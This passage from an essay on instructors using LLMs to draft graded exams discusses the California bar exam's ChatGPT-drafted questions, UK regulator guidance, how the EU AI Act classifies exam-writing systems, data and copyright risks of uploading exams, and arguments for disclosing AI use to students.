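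The timing of the review matters too. The subject expert raised the six doubts after the State Bar had uploaded the exam, when it was too late to revise the questions. ACS heard about them only after choosing which questions should count, and then had to remove four more. An instructor who spots a problem after the exam is locked should write it down and send it to whoever will mark the exam.

Five days after the court's demand, the State Bar filed a petition listing every ChatGPT question with its subject, difficulty, discrimination, the share of people who chose each option, and the reason for dropping it if it didn't count. It could do this without publishing the questions. A university department that records where each question came from could give students the same kind of table.

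The State Bar's rule of dropping every question with negative discrimination does not suit small classes, where sound questions can easily have negative discrimination by chance. About 3,900 people took the multiple-choice section of the bar exam, so chance would typically move a question's discrimination by only about 0.016.

### Rules in England and at individual universities

The Office for Students (OfS) and Advance HE jointly researched AI between June and September 2026. Their report, *Making AI work for students* (Office for Students, 2026), draws on conversations with more than 300 students and staff. *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector* (McVitty, 2026) adds that 91 of them were students or student representatives. Such conversations can show what people worry about, but not how many lecturers use AI without disclosing it.

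The report suggests that good practice is likely to include checking the quality of AI-supported teaching materials and feedback, and telling students clearly where and how AI helped to produce them. This advice clearly covers practice quizzes, but it is less clear whether it was meant to cover graded exams, although the reasons for openness are at least as strong for exams.

The report also warns that widespread undeclared AI use could make teaching worse and weaken trust in academic standards, especially if institutions and academics aren't open about it. Goodman (2026) quotes this warning in an article about students' coursework, *Use of AI in university coursework making it almost impossible to assess*, but the warning's references to teaching and academics suggest that it concerns staff at least as much as students.

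None of this amounts to a ban on undisclosed AI-written exams. Fleming and Harrison-Graves write that heavy-handed intervention could hold back innovation, and that institutions are best placed to decide what works for them. But universities still have to assess students reliably, and the OfS can impose sanctions if they don't, according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026). A university could therefore face sanctions over the poor quality of an AI-written exam. Students may also apply pressure. Wonkhe's *OfS has handed SUs a rulebook for challenging how universities handle AI* (2026) picks out paragraphs that students' unions can raise with their universities.

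University rules differ in what they cover. According to Fleming and Harrison-Graves, the University of Bath requires each assessment either to take place in a closed, AI-free setting or to assume that students will use AI. That rule governs students' use of AI, so an instructor could follow it with an exam that an LLM wrote. The University of Kentucky (2025) has guidelines for teaching staff, which warn that AI performs some tasks well and others less well, and that its risks bear on legal, ethical and professional standards.

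A University of Luxembourg guide for people who use generative AI in educational assessment covers transparency, documentation, data protection and accountability, among other issues (Ripoll Y Schmitz and Sonnleitner, 2026). An instructor whose university has no rule on AI-written exams could draft one around these four issues.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers exam writing

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these include systems intended to decide on admissions, evaluate learning outcomes or monitor students for prohibited behaviour during tests. The Technical University of Denmark's page *EU Legislation* lists human oversight, quality management and risk assessment among the requirements.

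Writing an exam is a step towards evaluating what students have learned, but the LLM that writes it doesn't evaluate anyone. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, and a consultation on them ran until 23 July. The European Commission gives these examples from education, among others:

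| AI system | High-risk? |
| --- | --- |
| Proposes grades for tests that count towards a final evaluation | Yes |
| Checks a teacher's exam for errors and ambiguous wording | No, because it improves work a person has already done |
| Generates questions for assessing whether someone is ready for a level of education | No, because it only does preparatory work |
| Calculates a student's average grade | No, because it performs a narrow procedural task |

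An LLM that drafts questions for a graded exam isn't on the list. The closest example is the readiness tool, which also produces questions for an educator to use. By that comparison, drafting is preparatory work and not high-risk, as long as the instructor decides what goes into the exam.

The exam checker example, however, suggests that an LLM that writes questions may be high-risk. The Commission exempts the checker partly because it does not change the exam's core content or difficulty, and writing the questions affects both. An instructor who gives students an LLM's exam without reading it would find it hard to call the LLM's work preparatory. A product that both writes and grades the exam would be high-risk because of the grading.

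The e-Assessment Association, which works with organisations that run digital assessments, wants a clear distinction between drafting questions and evaluating learners. Its *Not all AI in assessment is high risk* argues that the two carry different risks. That seems right when an instructor reviews the exam, because they can reject a bad question before it affects anyone. But the guidelines won't settle the matter even in their final form, because they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains.

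The duties for high-risk systems in education were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Guides written before the amendment, including the one by Ripoll Y Schmitz and Sonnleitner from March 2026, give the old date.

Under Article 6 of the Act, a supplier that considers its education product exempt from the high-risk category must document its reasons before selling it and must also register, according to Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. A university that buys exam-writing software can ask for that document. The exemptions don't apply to systems that profile people. Picking each student's questions from a record of their interests or past performance might count as profiling, which is another reason to avoid tailored stories in graded exams.

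### Uploading exams and course materials

An instructor who pastes last year's exam into a chatbot gives a copy to an outside company. If the contract lets the provider keep the text or train models on it, the university no longer fully controls the questions, and the instructor may have broken the university's rules on exam security. A licence that the university has negotiated is usually safer than a personal account, provided that it forbids the provider to keep the text or train on it.

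An instructor can also easily upload an exam without meaning to. The University of Kentucky notes that generative AI is now part of Microsoft 365, Google Workspace, Zoom and Canvas, so an instructor may come across it in the program they use to type the exam.

Often the LLM doesn't need the confidential text. In California, ACS started from a list of topics, and an instructor can likewise describe the skill, the level and the limits on the numbers. When real exam questions are necessary, for example to calibrate difficulty predictions, a model that runs on the university's own computers can process them without sending them outside the university. Students' names are never necessary, because the percentage of students who chose each option is enough.

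Publicly available material can still be under copyright. An instructor's own lecture slides may contain diagrams from a textbook. Permission to use a publisher's question bank in a course doesn't automatically include permission to upload it to an AI service. The library or whoever manages the licences can usually check this, and asking once for the whole course is better than guessing for each file.

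If an LLM's output closely reproduces a published question, its owner may complain to the university, and students who have seen the original get an unfair advantage. An instructor can check for this by searching the web for a distinctive phrase from each question, although this won't find questions behind a paywall.

Because of this risk, the State Bar required its human reviewers to make formal statements about their recent access to material owned by the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which produces the Multistate Bar Examination, and about any licensing agreements with it. Some people couldn't take part because they couldn't make these statements. The State Bar can't get that kind of assurance from a language model about the text it was trained on.

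### The case for telling students

The strongest reason to disclose AI use is that students may find out anyway, or wrongly believe that they have. Typos and odd phrasing on the California bar exam made people suspect AI. But nobody had copy-edited the questions, and only about one in seven came from ChatGPT, so people probably wrote some of the suspicious ones. If students don't know whether an instructor uses AI, they can blame it for any mistake.

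Equal treatment is another reason for instructors to disclose their use of AI. In HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, 94% of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in Britain said they used generative AI to help with assessed work. Advance HE, citing HEPI's research, reports that students are still uncertain about what is acceptable and that some worry about being falsely accused of cheating. An instructor who requires these students to declare their use of AI but doesn't disclose their own will look hypocritical.

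Instructors' use of AI for exams differs from students' use because an exam is supposed to measure what the student knows, not what the instructor knows. That difference justifies separate rules on who may use AI, but it doesn't justify instructors keeping their use secret. Explaining the difference before the exam is also much easier than explaining it after someone has complained.

Consent is a weaker argument, because students can't refuse a compulsory exam and nobody asks them to agree to questions from a textbook. It becomes stronger if the instructor wants to upload students' answers, or details of their interests or disabilities, because the instructor would then be sharing the students' own information.

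### The case for relying on the instructor's approval

Instructors have long borrowed questions from textbooks, colleagues and old exams, usually without saying so. It matters to students that a question is correct, covers course material and is fair. If the instructor has checked this and takes responsibility for the question, the origin of the first draft seems irrelevant. A disclosure rule would also have to define "AI-written". It isn't obvious that the label should apply if an LLM only supplied one distractor or shortened the instructor's question.

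Labeling exam questions as AI-written could do harm. Students who see the label may waste time looking for a trick or a mistake. They may also base an appeal on who wrote the question rather than on a flaw in it, such as having two correct answers.

These are good objections to labelling individual questions during an exam, but they are less convincing against a general statement at the start of the course. California also shows that expert approval of questions does not settle whether an institution has been open about using AI. The State Bar's questions had passed two reviews, and the court accepted the scores, but it still objected that nobody had told it about the AI.

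There is little direct evidence on how students react to disclosure. HEPI's survey covers students' own use of AI. In the Würzburg and Singapore exams, and in the field study by Isley and colleagues, participants didn't know which questions an LLM had written, so the results can't be used to tell what a label would have changed.

A large course could test the effect of disclosure with an ungraded quiz. The instructor would tell a random half of the students beforehand that an LLM had drafted the questions, tell the rest afterwards, and compare the two groups' scores and complaints. With 200 students and a standard deviation of 15 points, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 points. The comparison could easily miss smaller differences, but the students' comments might still be informative.

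Until there is better evidence, a short statement in the course handbook is the sensible choice. It could read: "I use an LLM to draft some exam questions. I solve and approve every question myself, and you can ask me to review any mark." The statement takes little effort to write, and students will know whom to approach. It also commits the instructor to reading every question.
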